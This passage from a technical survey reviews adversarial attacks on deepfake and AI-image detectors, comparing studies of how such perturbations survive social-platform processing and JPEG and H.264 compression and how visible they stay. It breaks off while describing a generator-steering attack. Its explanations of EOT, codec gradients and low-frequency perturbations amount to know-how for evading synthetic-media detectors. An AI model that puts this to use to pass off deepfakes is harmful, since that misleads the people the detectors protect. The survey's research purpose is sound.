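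Lv and colleagues write that this retraining also makes the generator better at simulating social platforms, but it never compares the generator's output with a downloaded picture. The retraining makes the generator better at erasing perturbations, and probably a less accurate copy of any particular platform. That could still be useful to someone who doesn't know where their photographs will be shared, since a perturbation that survives a generator trained to erase it may also survive ordinary processing.

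They tested the result by manually uploading 84 perturbed pictures per method to Facebook, WeChat and Weibo, another Chinese platform. The table shows mean average precision, which is high when a person's other photographs appear near the top of the results, so lower scores mean better protection. Each figure is an average over four retrieval networks, only one of which the attackers could access while computing the perturbation.

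| Photographs after sharing | Facebook | WeChat | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 84.3% | 82.7% | 84.8% |
| UTAP, an earlier universal perturbation | 33.0% | 33.7% | 18.8% |
| The method of Lv and colleagues | 23.2% | 26.1% | 17.5% |

The new perturbation protected the photographs better on all three platforms, though only slightly on Weibo. Much of the protection comes from the perturbation budget. UTAP, which was not designed to survive social platforms, also kept most of its effect at the same budget of 16 levels. None of the other methods in the comparison used a platform simulator, so the test doesn't show whether this generator works better than the simpler one it came from.

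In another experiment with simulated processing, Lv and colleagues compared the whole-picture pass, the tile pass and both together. They computed the perturbation on one network and tested it on another. After processing, precision was 33.7% with only the whole-picture pass, 34.1% with only the tile pass and 28.8% with both. Combining the passes therefore lowered precision by about five percentage points compared with either one alone, although part of this gain may come simply from processing each picture twice.

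### Keeping a simulator up to date

A simulator reproduces a platform's image processing as it was when the researchers collected their pictures, and Dell'Anna and colleagues note that platforms update this processing frequently. Liu and colleagues published more than 10,000 image pairs so that others could build on their work, but a simulator trained on them today would still imitate the old processing.

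In *Bridging the Gap*, Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of video uploads needed for a new measurement to fewer than 50 per resolution. They upload the videos, download the platform's copies and record the new dimensions. They then compress each original locally in H.264, a common video format, increasing the compression until the file uses no more data per second than the platform's copy. To imitate the platform on a new video, they use the output dimensions recorded for the most similar resolution and the average compression setting for those dimensions.

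To find out how many uploads this takes, they repeatedly drew random samples from 54 videos of the same resolution and estimated the setting from each sample. The estimates stabilized at about 30 videos. In 2025, limits on automated uploads left them with at most 26 videos for any one resolution on Facebook and YouTube, and their results there were less consistent than on Bluesky, where they had up to 54.

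Montibeller and colleagues made this tool to train deepfake detectors. With some exceptions, detectors trained further on the imitated copies performed about as well on shared videos as those trained on real shared copies. An attacker could use the tool to test a perturbation, but computing one would also require a surrogate gradient, because ordinary video compression involves rounding. The tool matches only the dimensions and the amount of data. Two encoders can produce files of the same size while discarding different details, so a perturbation that survives the imitation might still disappear on the platform.

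## Perturbations in compressed video

Video encoders discard fine detail much as JPEG does, but they also store most frames as changes to other frames. How much of a perturbation survives in a frame therefore depends partly on what the encoder kept of the frames around it. Most of the experiments use H.264, and some use motion JPEG, which stores each frame as a separate JPEG image.

### How H.264 differs from a series of JPEGs

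An H.264 encoder works through each frame block by block:

1. It predicts the block. Intra prediction extends nearby pixels of the same frame, for example by continuing the row above downwards. Inter prediction copies a similar block from another frame, called the reference frame.
2. For inter prediction, it searches the reference frame for the best match and stores the offset, called the motion vector. Copying the block from its shifted position is motion compensation.
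3. It subtracts the prediction from the actual block. The difference is the residual.
4. It transforms the residual into frequency coefficients, divides them by a quantization step and rounds them, as JPEG does with the picture itself. These blocks measure 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 pixels.
5. It decodes its own result, smooths the block edges with a deblocking filter and keeps the decoded frame as a reference for others.

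The encoder predicts from decoded frames because those are the only frames the viewer's software will have. Any loss in one frame can therefore spread to every frame that refers to it.

A group of pictures starts with an I-frame, which uses only intra prediction. P-frames can also copy from earlier frames, and B-frames can average blocks from two frames, often one earlier and one later. Frames after the next I-frame normally don't reference frames before it, so errors and perturbations don't spread past it.

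The quantization parameter, a number from 0 to 51, sets how coarsely the encoder rounds. The rounding step doubles each time the parameter rises by six, so it is 9 at a parameter of 23 and 64 at 40. Rate control adjusts the parameter during encoding, either to reach a chosen data rate or to hold quality roughly constant. In the second case, the user sets a constant rate factor (CRF), and a higher number again means stronger compression. Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) point out in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* that the same nominal setting degrades some pictures much more than others, which an average error rate hides. A perturbation that changes from frame to frame takes extra data to store, so an encoder with a fixed data rate has to compensate with coarser steps.

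### Predicted away, carried forward or smeared

An attacker might change every pixel of a still background by two levels up or down in one frame, then apply the opposite pattern in the next frame because the detector's gradient has changed. The encoder predicts the second frame from the first, so if the first pattern survives compression, the residual is four levels up or down at every pixel. If the residual's energy is spread evenly over the 16 coefficients of a 4 × 4 block, each coefficient has magnitude 4. With a quantization step of 9, they all round to zero, and the decoder repeats the first frame's block. The detector therefore receives the opposite of the perturbation the attacker computed for the second frame.

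At a quantization parameter of 40, the quantization step is 64. A change of four levels per pixel can move a coefficient of a 4 × 4 block by at most 16, so no pattern of this size would survive quantization.

Prediction can also help the attacker. If the same pattern fools the detector in both frames, the second frame needs no residual, and the pattern can persist until the next I-frame. When a face moves, motion compensation can move the pattern with it. A pattern that stays attached to the face should therefore survive better than one computed afresh for every frame.

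Motion compensation blurs fine patterns when the motion vector points between pixels, which H.264 allows in steps of a quarter pixel. The codec then computes the missing values as weighted averages of neighbouring pixels. For a half-pixel shift, this averaging reduces a pattern that alternates between +2 and −2 along a row to zero. B-frames can have the same effect, since the average of +2 in one reference frame and −2 in the other is zero.

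Intra prediction can stretch a perturbation. If the encoder copies the row of pixels above a 4 × 4 block down through the block, a two-level change in one of those pixels becomes a stripe four pixels long. The residual that would correct the stripe is small enough to round to zero at a quantization step of 9.

A perturbation may also change which block the encoder copies. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton et al., 2026) analyses an encoder that chooses the candidate with the smallest mean absolute difference from the current block. If every pixel in both frames changes by at most ε, each candidate's difference changes by at most 2ε. The best candidate can get worse by 2ε while the second-best improves by 2ε, so the motion vector is certain to stay the same only if the original gap between them exceeds 4ε.

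In their clips, the median gap was only 0.15 to 0.34 brightness levels. With a budget of one level, the guarantee covered 5–11% of blocks. The vectors in the other blocks will not necessarily all change, and practical encoders also consider how much data a vector takes, which may settle some near ties. But each vector that does change gives its block a new prediction and a new residual.

*NetFlick* (2023) exploits the dependence between frames in a neural video codec. Its perturbations enter the stored reference frames and spread from there to the rest of the group. They are designed to increase the data rate and visible distortion, but a classifier that later analyses the video also receives the damaged frames.

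### Why a codec has no simple gradient

With JPEG, the main obstacle for an attacker is the rounding step, whose gradient can be replaced with a surrogate. H.264 adds a long series of choices, such as which prediction to use and which block to copy. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves a choice unchanged but occasionally switches it to a very different one. Cakiroglu and colleagues note that the gradient of the motion vectors is therefore zero almost everywhere. To attack detectors that read motion vectors, they run a search using the actual codec and also follow gradients through smooth approximations.

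The frames also depend on each other. If x is a value in the current frame, p its prediction from an earlier decoded frame and Q the rounding of the residual, then, leaving out the transform and the deblocking filter,

decoded value = p + Q( x − p )

If the attacker gives Q a slope of s, the decoded value has slope s with respect to x and 1 − s with respect to p. True rounding has s = 0, so the gradient passes entirely to the earlier frame. The straight-through estimator sets s = 1, which makes the slope with respect to p zero and leaves the same gradient as if there were no codec. An attacker using it could not learn from the gradient that a change in one frame persists into the next. A realistic slope lies between these extremes and varies by block, depending on how much of the residual the encoder keeps.

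Bistroń and Piotrowski conclude that no compact differentiable expression reproduces such a codec, because its output depends on the content, the encoder's settings and the group-of-pictures structure. As with JPEG, an attacker can still use the real codec in the forward pass and a differentiable approximation in the backward pass, but must then encode a whole sequence of frames at every step of the attack.

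### Real and simulated codecs in watermarking

Watermarking researchers have the same problem, since a watermark is also a faint pattern that has to survive compression. They usually train two networks together, an embedder that adds the pattern and an extractor that reads it. Training the embedder requires a gradient through whatever happens to the video between the two networks.

One solution is to train a separate network to imitate the codec. *LVMark* (2024), which describes a watermark for video generators, adapts this method from an earlier system called DVMark. A simple network learns to approximate H.264 output from uncompressed video. The researchers then freeze this network and place it in the training loop, where it provides the gradient that the real codec lacks.

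Zhou, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Watermarking for Video Forgery Detection with Improved Imperceptibility and Robustness*, developed a watermark that shows which parts of a video have been altered, using a simulator together with real H.264. The simulator is a weighted sum of five processed copies of the video: one resized, two blurred in different ways, and two compressed frame by frame as strong and weak JPEG. They fitted the weights to real H.264 output at CRF 17, 23 and 29. The two JPEG copies received the largest weights at every setting, which makes sense because JPEG and H.264 both round frequency coefficients. At two of the three settings, the published weights add up to a negative number, which would make the simulated picture negative, so the software presumably rescales them before applying the formula.

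Training rotates among resizing, blurring, the simulated codec and real H.264. For the real codec, Zhou and colleagues compute the difference between the compressed and uncompressed video and add it as if it were fixed noise. This amounts to using the straight-through estimator for the whole codec. They alternate because real encoding is much slower than their simulator, and they report that training with the real codec but without the simulator gave worse results on compressed video.

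Without an attack, the finished system located altered regions with an F1 score of 0.99 (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1). After H.264 compression, the score was 0.87 at CRF 17, 0.84 at CRF 23 and 0.75 at CRF 29. Training used the same settings, so the test does not measure how well the watermark survives an encoder not used in training.

Zhou and colleagues also replaced their network with one that treated frames as independent images, as an attacker does when computing perturbations frame by frame. The watermark then no longer located forgeries after video compression, even though it altered the video more, with a PSNR of 34.95 dB instead of 37.78 dB. They attribute the failure to patterns that were inconsistent over time.

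Another way to avoid the missing gradient is to freeze the embedder and train only the extractor on real compressed files. Bistroń and Piotrowski tested this with a 64-bit watermark in still images. At CRF 16, an extractor trained without a codec misread 10.9% of the bits, while one trained on real H.264 misread 20.3%. At CRF 23, the error rates were 29.9% and 40.0% (random guessing would give 50%). Training on the codec made the extractor worse at the same settings used in training, although similar training on blur worked very well.

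Bistroń and Piotrowski's explanation is that the embedder had placed the watermark without any information about compression, so the extractor could not recover what the codec had removed. Video Seal, another watermarking system, did improve when its developers trained the extractor further on distorted video, but they had first trained the embedder and extractor together. Bistroń and Piotrowski's experiment covers only one extractor design, and still images reveal little about motion prediction. If their explanation is right, an attacker also has to account for the codec when computing an adversarial perturbation, because the attacker cannot adjust the detector afterwards to read it better.

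### The experiments of 2020

Hussain and colleagues built their attack using expectation over transformation (EOT) with four simple operations and no real or simulated codec. They then tested whether the resulting perturbations also survived compression.

They attacked two detectors that classify each frame separately, XceptionNet and the smaller MesoNet. The test videos came from FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated faces, with 70 videos for each of four manipulation methods. Each perturbation could change a colour value by up to 16 levels over at most 100 steps. In every step, the EOT version averaged over 12 altered copies of the face, three from each of these groups:

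- blurring;
- random noise;
- shifts of up to 20 pixels in each direction;
- shrinking by a factor of two to five, then enlarging to the original size.

The success rate is the share of frames that the detector labelled real. Distortion is the largest change to any colour value in each frame, averaged over the frames, on a scale where 1 is the full brightness range.

| | XceptionNet, ordinary attack | XceptionNet, EOT | MesoNet, ordinary attack | MesoNet, EOT |
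|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, uncompressed | 99.85% | 99.91% | 98.15% | 99.67% |
| Success, motion JPEG | 58.46% | 98.23% | 92.72% | 99.50% |
| Mean distortion | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.025 |

These figures come from the tables in the paper, whose text gives slightly different results for EOT after compression (98.07% and 99.83%).

Saving the video as motion JPEG removed much of the ordinary attack's effect on XceptionNet but little of its effect on MesoNet. The effect on XceptionNet also varied widely with the manipulation method. Only 43% of the perturbed frames from two face-swapping methods still passed as real, compared with 95% of the frames from NeuralTextures, which alters facial expressions. XceptionNet was also least accurate on unperturbed NeuralTextures videos, so those frames may have been closer to its boundary between real and fake before the attack.

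EOT used perturbations about three times as large as the ordinary attack, or roughly 3.3 levels instead of one against XceptionNet. Part of the reason is that the EOT attack did not stop as soon as a frame passed as real, but continued until it also succeeded on the sampled transformations. To separate the effect of the method from that of size, Hussain and colleagues compared both at a distortion of 0.008, or about two levels:

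| Attack on XceptionNet | Mean distortion | Success after motion JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.004 | 58.46% |
| Ordinary, enlarged | 0.008 | 74.69% |
| EOT, reduced | 0.008 | 84.96% |
| EOT | 0.013 | 98.23% |

At equal distortion, EOT accounts for only ten of the about 40 percentage points of improvement from 58.46% to 98.23%. The rest came with larger perturbations. The split might differ at another perturbation size, but comparing the two figures clearly overstates what the transformations achieved by themselves.

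EOT still helped against a format that the attack never simulated. Preparing for blurring and shrinking should favour coarse patterns, which JPEG also tends to keep. Hussain and colleagues did not test the four operations separately, so the relative importance of each is unknown.

"Adversarial Deepfakes" also tested its expectation over transformation (EOT) attack on videos saved in H.264 at several compression settings. Even at a setting of 40, which FaceForensics++ uses for its low-quality videos, XceptionNet classified 80.39% of the frames as real and MesoNet 90.50%. The perturbations therefore survived H.264's prediction between frames, although the attack treated every frame as a separate image.

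Hussain and colleagues did not put the ordinary attack through H.264 in this test, so it is unclear how much EOT contributed. They also did not report how many unperturbed fakes passed as real at setting 40, so the 80.39% may include many frames that would have passed after compression alone. They saved the videos locally, without the resizing that a platform might add.

They also attacked a detector that analyses seven frames at a time, spaced a fifteenth of a second apart. The detector was part of the third-placed entry in the DeepFake Detection Challenge, which Facebook hosted. On 200 fake videos from the challenge, it recognised 91.74% of the unperturbed sequences as fake.

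| Attack on the sequence detector | Mean distortion | Success, uncompressed | Success, motion JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.037 | 100% | 77.67% |
| EOT | 0.059 | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary attack needed more than nine levels of distortion to fool the sequence detector, compared with one for XceptionNet, and EOT used about 15 of the 16 levels available. The sequence detector was therefore harder to fool with a small change, but it offered no protection within the permitted budget. Hussain and colleagues tested it only with motion JPEG. H.264 would have been more informative because it alters the relation between frames, which such a detector analyses.

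When the attacker could see only the detectors' output probabilities, EOT raised the attack's success rate after motion JPEG compression from 63.69% to 83.94% against XceptionNet and from 24.43% to 51.02% against the sequence detector.

### What the 2021 follow-ups added

Two papers extended this work to the leading entries in the DeepFake Detection Challenge. *Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) repeated the earlier compression results and added new attacks. The shorter *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues) reported the same new attacks. Both included attacks that make a detector label real videos as fake.

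They mainly wanted to know whether a perturbation made for one detector also fools others. Detectors find and crop the face differently, so the perturbation has to tolerate shifts and resizing even in uncompressed video. EOT helped with this too. Perturbations made for one EfficientNet detector fooled three others on 49.5–94% of videos with the ordinary attack and 72–99% with EOT. For perturbations made for an XceptionNet detector, the success rate rose from 12–13% to 33.5–49%. EOT also raised mean distortion across all four detectors from 0.0077 to 0.0135.

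The two papers give identical success rates for these attacks but describe different transformations. Neekhara and colleagues leave out blurring and use much stronger noise, whereas the longer paper refers to the settings from 2020. At least one of the descriptions must be wrong, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

Both papers also tested universal perturbations, where a single pattern is applied to every frame of every video. At a budget of 40 levels, a pattern computed for one detector fooled that detector every time and three others on at least 75% of videos. At this size, the pattern was more visible than perturbations computed for individual frames.

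Neither paper tested whether the transferred or universal perturbations survive a codec. The universal ones are especially worth testing because their pattern stays the same and moves with the face, so an encoder that predicts a frame from the previous one might copy the pattern instead of removing it, though this is conjecture.

### Newer detectors and codecs

More recent detectors often look for video generated from scratch. To test attacks on these detectors, Cakiroglu and colleagues assembled 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real clips of political events. They found that changes of one brightness level caused detectors not built to resist attacks to miss nearly every generated clip.

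STREAM, one of these detectors, could be fooled on the median generated clip by a perturbation of an estimated 0.08 levels, which is less than an ordinary video file can store. A one-level attack could move that clip's score about twelve times as far as necessary, so compression could undo much of the movement without restoring the correct label. Detectors based on an encoder already trained on perturbed images were much harder to fool, requiring median perturbations of 5.3 to 8.4 levels.

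Some newer detectors read the motion vectors and residuals in a compressed file instead of its pixels. Ordinary attacks have no gradient through the codec, so these detectors can appear robust, as JPEG once did. Cakiroglu and colleagues consider this apparent robustness misleading because a one-level attack can alter many motion vectors.

Other recent papers study attacks and compression separately, or study only compression. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) reports adversarial attacks and H.264 re-encoding in separate experiments. Its attacks alter the detector's internal representation of the video, so they produce no perturbed file to compress. *Mind the Rift* (2026) includes H.265, the successor to H.264, but only for clips without adversarial perturbations. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) simulates 20 rounds of re-encoding, also without perturbations, and finds that this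 re-encoding erases the faint high-frequency traces that distinguish generated from real video.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether adversarial perturbations still fool a deepfake detector after compression with H.265 or AV1. Results for H.264 may not carry over, because these newer codecs use a wider range of block sizes, predict each block's contents differently and apply additional filters to the decoded frames.

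## Where surviving perturbations sit in the image and how visible they are

Compression and resizing remove fine patterns more easily than broad ones, so a perturbation built to survive them has to rely on broader patterns, which people tend to notice more, especially on smooth skin. An attacker who generates the picture can instead steer the generator towards pictures that the detector accepts, without adding a pattern. This changes the picture itself in a way that a pixel budget does not measure.

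### Restricting a perturbation to low frequencies

In the earlier two-frequency example, averaging over shared copies moved the perturbation towards the low frequency. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, controlled the frequencies directly by applying a discrete cosine transform (DCT) to the whole perturbation, setting some of the coefficients to zero and letting the attack use only the rest. On ImageNet photographs of 299 × 299 pixels, they compared low, middle, high and randomly chosen frequencies, keeping the same number of coefficients each time. Low frequencies worked best throughout, so having fewer possibilities to search does not fully explain the benefit.

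Restricting the perturbation to low frequencies weakened the attack against an ordinary classifier. It strengthened the attack against a classifier trained on perturbed images, most of all when a defence processed the picture first. The four defences were a trained denoiser, random resizing with padding, a mixture of shifts, zooms and rotations, and median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Sharma and colleagues computed the perturbations without simulating any of these steps, yet the defences added almost no protection against low-frequency perturbations. Platforms also resize and filter pictures, so the result probably carries over to them in part, though the classifier behind the defences was not a deepfake detector.

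Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) found a similar effect with JPEG in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*. Their attacker could see only whether ResNet-50 still gave the right label after compression at quality 75. The attack starts from a picture that the classifier gets wrong and moves it towards the original by trying random changes. The search made no progress with changes at all frequencies, but low-frequency changes reduced the mean squared error to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. The surviving perturbation was not small, with a typical change of eight levels per colour value, or a PSNR of 30 dB.

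"Low frequency" refers to quite different patterns in these two papers. One of Sharma and colleagues' main settings allows waves as short as 4.7 pixels, or frequencies 0 to 3 of the eight JPEG uses in each direction. Guo, Frank and Weinberger often restrict the perturbation to waves of at least 16 pixels, which leaves only frequencies 0 and 1.

An attacker can also get broader patterns by choosing a different model to attack. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) finds that perturbations computed on a network trained on perturbed images contain more low-frequency energy than those computed on an ordinary network. *Guessing Smart* (2018) instead draws random changes from Perlin noise, a smooth texture used in computer graphics, because many defences filter out only high frequencies.

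Some detectors ignore broad patterns, though. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) attacked twelve detectors at once, with a budget of two levels, for a 2026 contest in making and detecting deepfakes. They first blurred the perturbation to concentrate it in low frequencies. This worked against frequency-based detectors but never fooled one that uses SRM filters, which strip out smooth content and keep the fine residue. Replacing the blur with a differentiable JPEG step raised the success rate against that detector to 83.4%. Simulating compression lets the optimization keep the fine detail that can survive, which a blur would discard.

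### DuFIA and the frequencies a detector uses

Working in the frequency domain does not necessarily mean favouring low frequencies. DuFIA, an attack by Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*, uses frequencies to find out what detectors have in common. It estimates how much each internal feature of one detector contributes to the answer, in two ways:

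- In the spatial branch, it averages the gradients over copies of the picture at different brightness levels, from nearly black to normal.
- In the frequency branch, it adds noise to the picture, multiplies each DCT coefficient by a random factor and computes the gradient for the result.

DuFIA averages the two estimates and perturbs the picture to change the features that matter most. The attack is meant to fool other detectors too, and it includes no simulated compression.

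The researchers computed perturbations with a budget of eight levels on one detector, UnivFD, then tested them on another, RINE. The table gives RINE's accuracy on one set of images. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much the perturbation lowers accuracy beyond the effect of compression alone.

| JPEG quality | Unperturbed | DuFIA | Accuracy lost to the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
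| No compression | 99.3% | 23.5% | 75.8 points |
| 90 | 98.7% | 30.1% | 68.6 points |
| 60 | 90.0% | 44.5% | 45.5 points |
| 30 | 88.5% | 55.1% | 33.4 points |

Compression at quality 30 removed more than half of the damage, but RINE's accuracy was still only 55.1%, little better than chance if half the images were real and half generated. DuFIA did more damage than the other attacks tested at all three quality settings. Combining the spatial and frequency domains contributed little to this lead. Before compression, RINE's accuracy was 25.4% with the spatial branch alone, 24.0% with the frequency branch alone and 23.5% with both.

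### Why the second requirement cannot make a perturbation smaller

An attacker may need to fool a detector on both the original file and the re-encoded copy. Let A be the set of perturbations that succeed on the original, and B the set that succeed on the copy. Then

smallest size in both A and B ≥ max( smallest size in A, smallest size in B )

Any perturbation in both A and B must be at least as large as the smallest one in each set. This holds for every detector, codec and measure of size, as long as the measure stays the same. The two sides are equal if, for example, the smallest perturbation that fools the detector on the original also survives.

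The inequality does not imply that the copy is harder to attack than the original. Re-encoding sometimes makes a detector miss an unperturbed fake, and B then includes a perturbation of size zero. An attacker who cares only about the public copy might therefore need a smaller change than one who also has to pass a scan at upload. Stronger compression usually requires more distortion. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, for example, the L2 size was about 0.6 for Facebook and 2.9 for WeChat.

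A paper can still correctly report that its robust attack changed pictures less than an ordinary attack did. Attacks rarely find the smallest possible perturbation, and projected gradient descent (PGD) with a fixed budget is not designed to. The result occurs because the ordinary attack changed the pictures more than it needed to, not because robustness made the task easier.

Kim and colleagues considered detectors that crop the face before analysing it. Within their two-level budget, they could not find a perturbation that fooled detectors on both the full picture and the cropped face. They call this structurally infeasible, but a failed search does not prove that no such perturbation exists.

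### Equal success and equal distortion

An attack's success rate after re-encoding rises with the distortion it adds. Two attacks can therefore be compared by how much distortion each needs to reach a given success rate, or by how often each succeeds at a given level of distortion. Papers often use results from one kind of comparison to support a claim about the other.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger compared perturbations at equal success. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a small perturbation, on uncompressed pictures and limited it to progressively lower frequencies. The last two columns are calculated from their mean squared errors.

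| Share of frequencies allowed | Success | Mean squared error | Typical change | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.0000278 | 1.3 levels | 45.6 dB |
| 1/64 | 100% | 0.0000694 | 2.1 levels | 41.6 dB |
| 1/256 | 95.5% | 0.000161 | 3.2 levels | 37.9 dB |
| 1/1,024 | 56.0% | 0.000156 | 3.2 levels | 38.1 dB |

In the first two rows, the attack always succeeds, but the low-frequency version needs 2.5 times the squared error, or about 1.6 times the L2 length. The bottom row has slightly less distortion than the one above it, but the attack fails on 44% of the pictures, so the lower distortion does not make it more efficient.

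Hussain and colleagues compared attacks at the same distortion, about two levels, and found that expectation over transformation raised success from 74.69% to 84.96%. This does not show how much more distortion the ordinary attack would need to reach the same success rate. The difference in success also depends on the distortion budget. Both attacks fail at a very small budget and succeed at a very large one, so a test at either extreme would suggest that preparing for compression makes no difference. Reporting success at several budgets avoids this problem.

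Two attacks with the same budget can distort an image by different amounts, because one may push every colour value to the limit while the other changes only a few. Perturbations that cause the same amount of distortion can also differ in how visible they are.

### Blotches on smooth skin

At a normal viewing distance, the eye blends very fine patterns together but can still make out broader ones of the same strength. Texture also hides changes of a similar scale. A pattern a few pixels wide may disappear among strands of hair but stand out on a cheek, where neighbouring pixels are nearly alike. JPEG's example tables use small quantization steps at the frequencies where people see errors most easily, so the changes that survive compression best are often the most visible.

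Colour changes that survive JPEG tend to form even broader patches. With the usual subsampling, one block of a colour channel covers 16 × 16 pixels of the picture. At quality 75, a uniform tint of little more than half a level across that block can survive rounding. Most finer colour patterns have a quantization step of about 50, so a pattern that starts at zero needs a change of about four levels, all in that one pattern, to survive. The surviving part of a colour perturbation is therefore likely to look like faint, soft-edged patches.

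How visible these patches are depends on their strength. At a budget of 16 levels, Sharma and colleagues found low-frequency perturbations visible but unrestricted ones imperceptible. Guo, Frank and Weinberger could not see theirs, even at the lowest frequencies, but the typical change was only two or three levels. Both groups judged visibility by their own impressions.

In *TIGA*, Du, Bao and colleagues (2026) show enlarged patches of skin perturbed by different attacks, each with a budget of 16 levels. PGD and the single-step fast gradient sign method left an even speckle, while two query-based attacks, Square and BruSLe, left coloured blotches. Neither Square nor BruSLe was designed to survive compression, so blotches alone are not a sign of a robust perturbation.

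*Active Fake* (2024) says many attacks on deepfake detectors leave visible artefacts because they ignore the content of the face. One remedy is to move the perturbation into textured areas. *Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?* (2026) does this with a mask for a protective video perturbation, and reports that adapting to different regions was critical to its results. On a close-up portrait, however, hair, eyebrows and clothing may offer too little room, particularly if the detector relies mainly on the skin. Changes in textured areas also tend to be fine, so resizing can average them away.

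### What the usual measures miss

Suppose an 8 × 8 patch of skin has a uniform brightness of 150. One perturbation brightens the whole patch by eight levels. Another alternates between +8 and −8 from pixel to pixel.

| Measure | Whole patch brighter | Fine checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 8 | 8 |
| L2 | 64 | 64 |
| PSNR | 30.1 dB | 30.1 dB |
| SSIM | 0.999 | 0.48 |

L-infinity records only the largest change, so it ignores how many pixels changed and how they are arranged. L2 depends on the number of changed pixels but not on their arrangement or location, so it gives the same result for a patch on a forehead and a patch hidden in foliage. L2 can also exaggerate a change. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that rotating or shifting a picture slightly is almost impossible to notice but produces a large distance. PSNR is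 the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, so for pictures of the same size it adds nothing to L2. The 32.7 dB of *MetaCloak-JPEG* corresponds to a typical change of about six levels but does not show where the changes are.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of two pictures:

SSIM = (2mm′ + 6.5)(2c + 58.5) / [ (m² + m′² + 6.5)(v + v′ + 58.5) ]

Here m and m′ are the average brightness of the window in each picture, v and v′ are the variances, and c is the covariance, which measures how closely the two patterns match. The constants are the usual ones for 255 brightness levels. A change in average brightness hardly affects the score, while a new pattern on a flat surface lowers it sharply. Windows that straddle the edge of the brighter patch score about 0.79, but a gradual edge would lower the score less. SSIM can therefore penalize a fine pattern that compression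 will erase while hardly changing across much of a broad one that survives.

LPIPS feeds both pictures to a neural network and compares the network's internal responses. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested it against people's judgments of several kinds of attack, and found that the version based on AlexNet, an early image classifier, matched those judgments best among the networks it tried. But because LPIPS relies on a neural network, it can be attacked too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes imperceptible perturbations that reverse such a measure's ranking of which pictures are more alike, without changing people's judgments.

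In the DuFIA experiments, all six attacks had similar image-quality scores, with PSNR between 32.5 and 33.4 dB, SSIM between 0.854 and 0.881, and LPIPS between 0.062 and 0.089. DuFIA scored best on all three, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence that it has the best visual quality. The differences are small, and a visible patch on a cheek could easily have little effect on a score averaged over the whole image.

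Researchers often choose a measure of visibility out of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms such as L2 or L-infinity. Half of those 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception. In the paper's own behavioural study, none of pixel norms, SSIM or distances between a neural network's internal representations matched what people perceived.

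### Tests with human viewers

Few studies of human viewers bear directly on perturbations that survive compression. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked people to identify perturbed images. Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations but detected those of four and eight levels with some consistency.

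*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested perturbations against models that answer questions about pictures. Participants labelled 25 perturbed and 25 unmodified images. They identified 42% of the perturbed images at a budget of 16 levels and 27.4% at eight. These percentages mean little without the false-alarm rate, because someone who labelled 42% of all images "perturbed" at random would score the same. Participants wrongly labelled more unmodified images as perturbed in the eight-level test.

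A second test compared four attacks, all with an L-infinity budget of 16 levels. Ten people each saw 40 images, all of them perturbed, but were told that exactly half were and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because every image was perturbed, these figures rank the attacks by visibility and are not detection rates. Attacks with the same budget can therefore differ greatly in how visible they are.

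*Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?* asked participants whether each of 400 videos looked suspicious or fake. Its protective perturbation is meant to make forgeries fail visibly, with purple artefacts in every frame, so a high share of "fake" answers can mean that the protection works. These answers do not show whether the owner of a protected video would object to the perturbation.

None of these tests measured how well viewers notice compression-resistant perturbations on faces after a platform has processed them. Researchers' impressions are no substitute, because they conflict. Sharma and colleagues considered unrestricted perturbations imperceptible even at 32 levels, while *Demiguise Attack* (2021) describes the noise from attacks with pixel-norm limits as very obvious.

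### What viewers see after sharing

People on a platform normally see the re-encoded copy and have no original to compare it with. They are used to block edges and smeared detail in compressed pictures, so they may blame the platform for a faint blotch. A fair test would show people re-encoded copies of both the perturbed and the unperturbed picture, not two uncompressed files.

Compression probably hides some perturbations better than others. Dell'Anna and colleagues measured an average PSNR of 36.2 dB for pictures shared on Facebook. The perturbation in *MetaCloak-JPEG* has about 2.2 times as much squared error as Facebook introduces, so the platform's artefacts may not be strong enough to hide it. The perturbations of Guo, Frank and Weinberger, at 41.6 dB, have less than a third of Facebook's squared error. But PSNR doesn't measure where the errors are, and on smooth skin JPEG may add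 too few artefacts to hide even a weak pattern.

Re-encoding can also make a perturbation more visible. A slight change can push a block's average colour to the next value that JPEG can store, as in the earlier example where rounding turned a change of 4 into one of 10. A soft gradient across a cheek may then become a visible step between neighbouring blocks.

### Steering the generator

TIGA, short for Trajectory-Injected Generative Attack, adds no pattern to a finished picture. It works inside a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in a series of steps. The model works on a compact version of the picture, called a latent, in which each position corresponds to about 8 × 8 pixels. At each step, TIGA predicts the finished picture and tests small changes to its latent on the detector. For a latent z, a direction u and a small distance ρ, it computes

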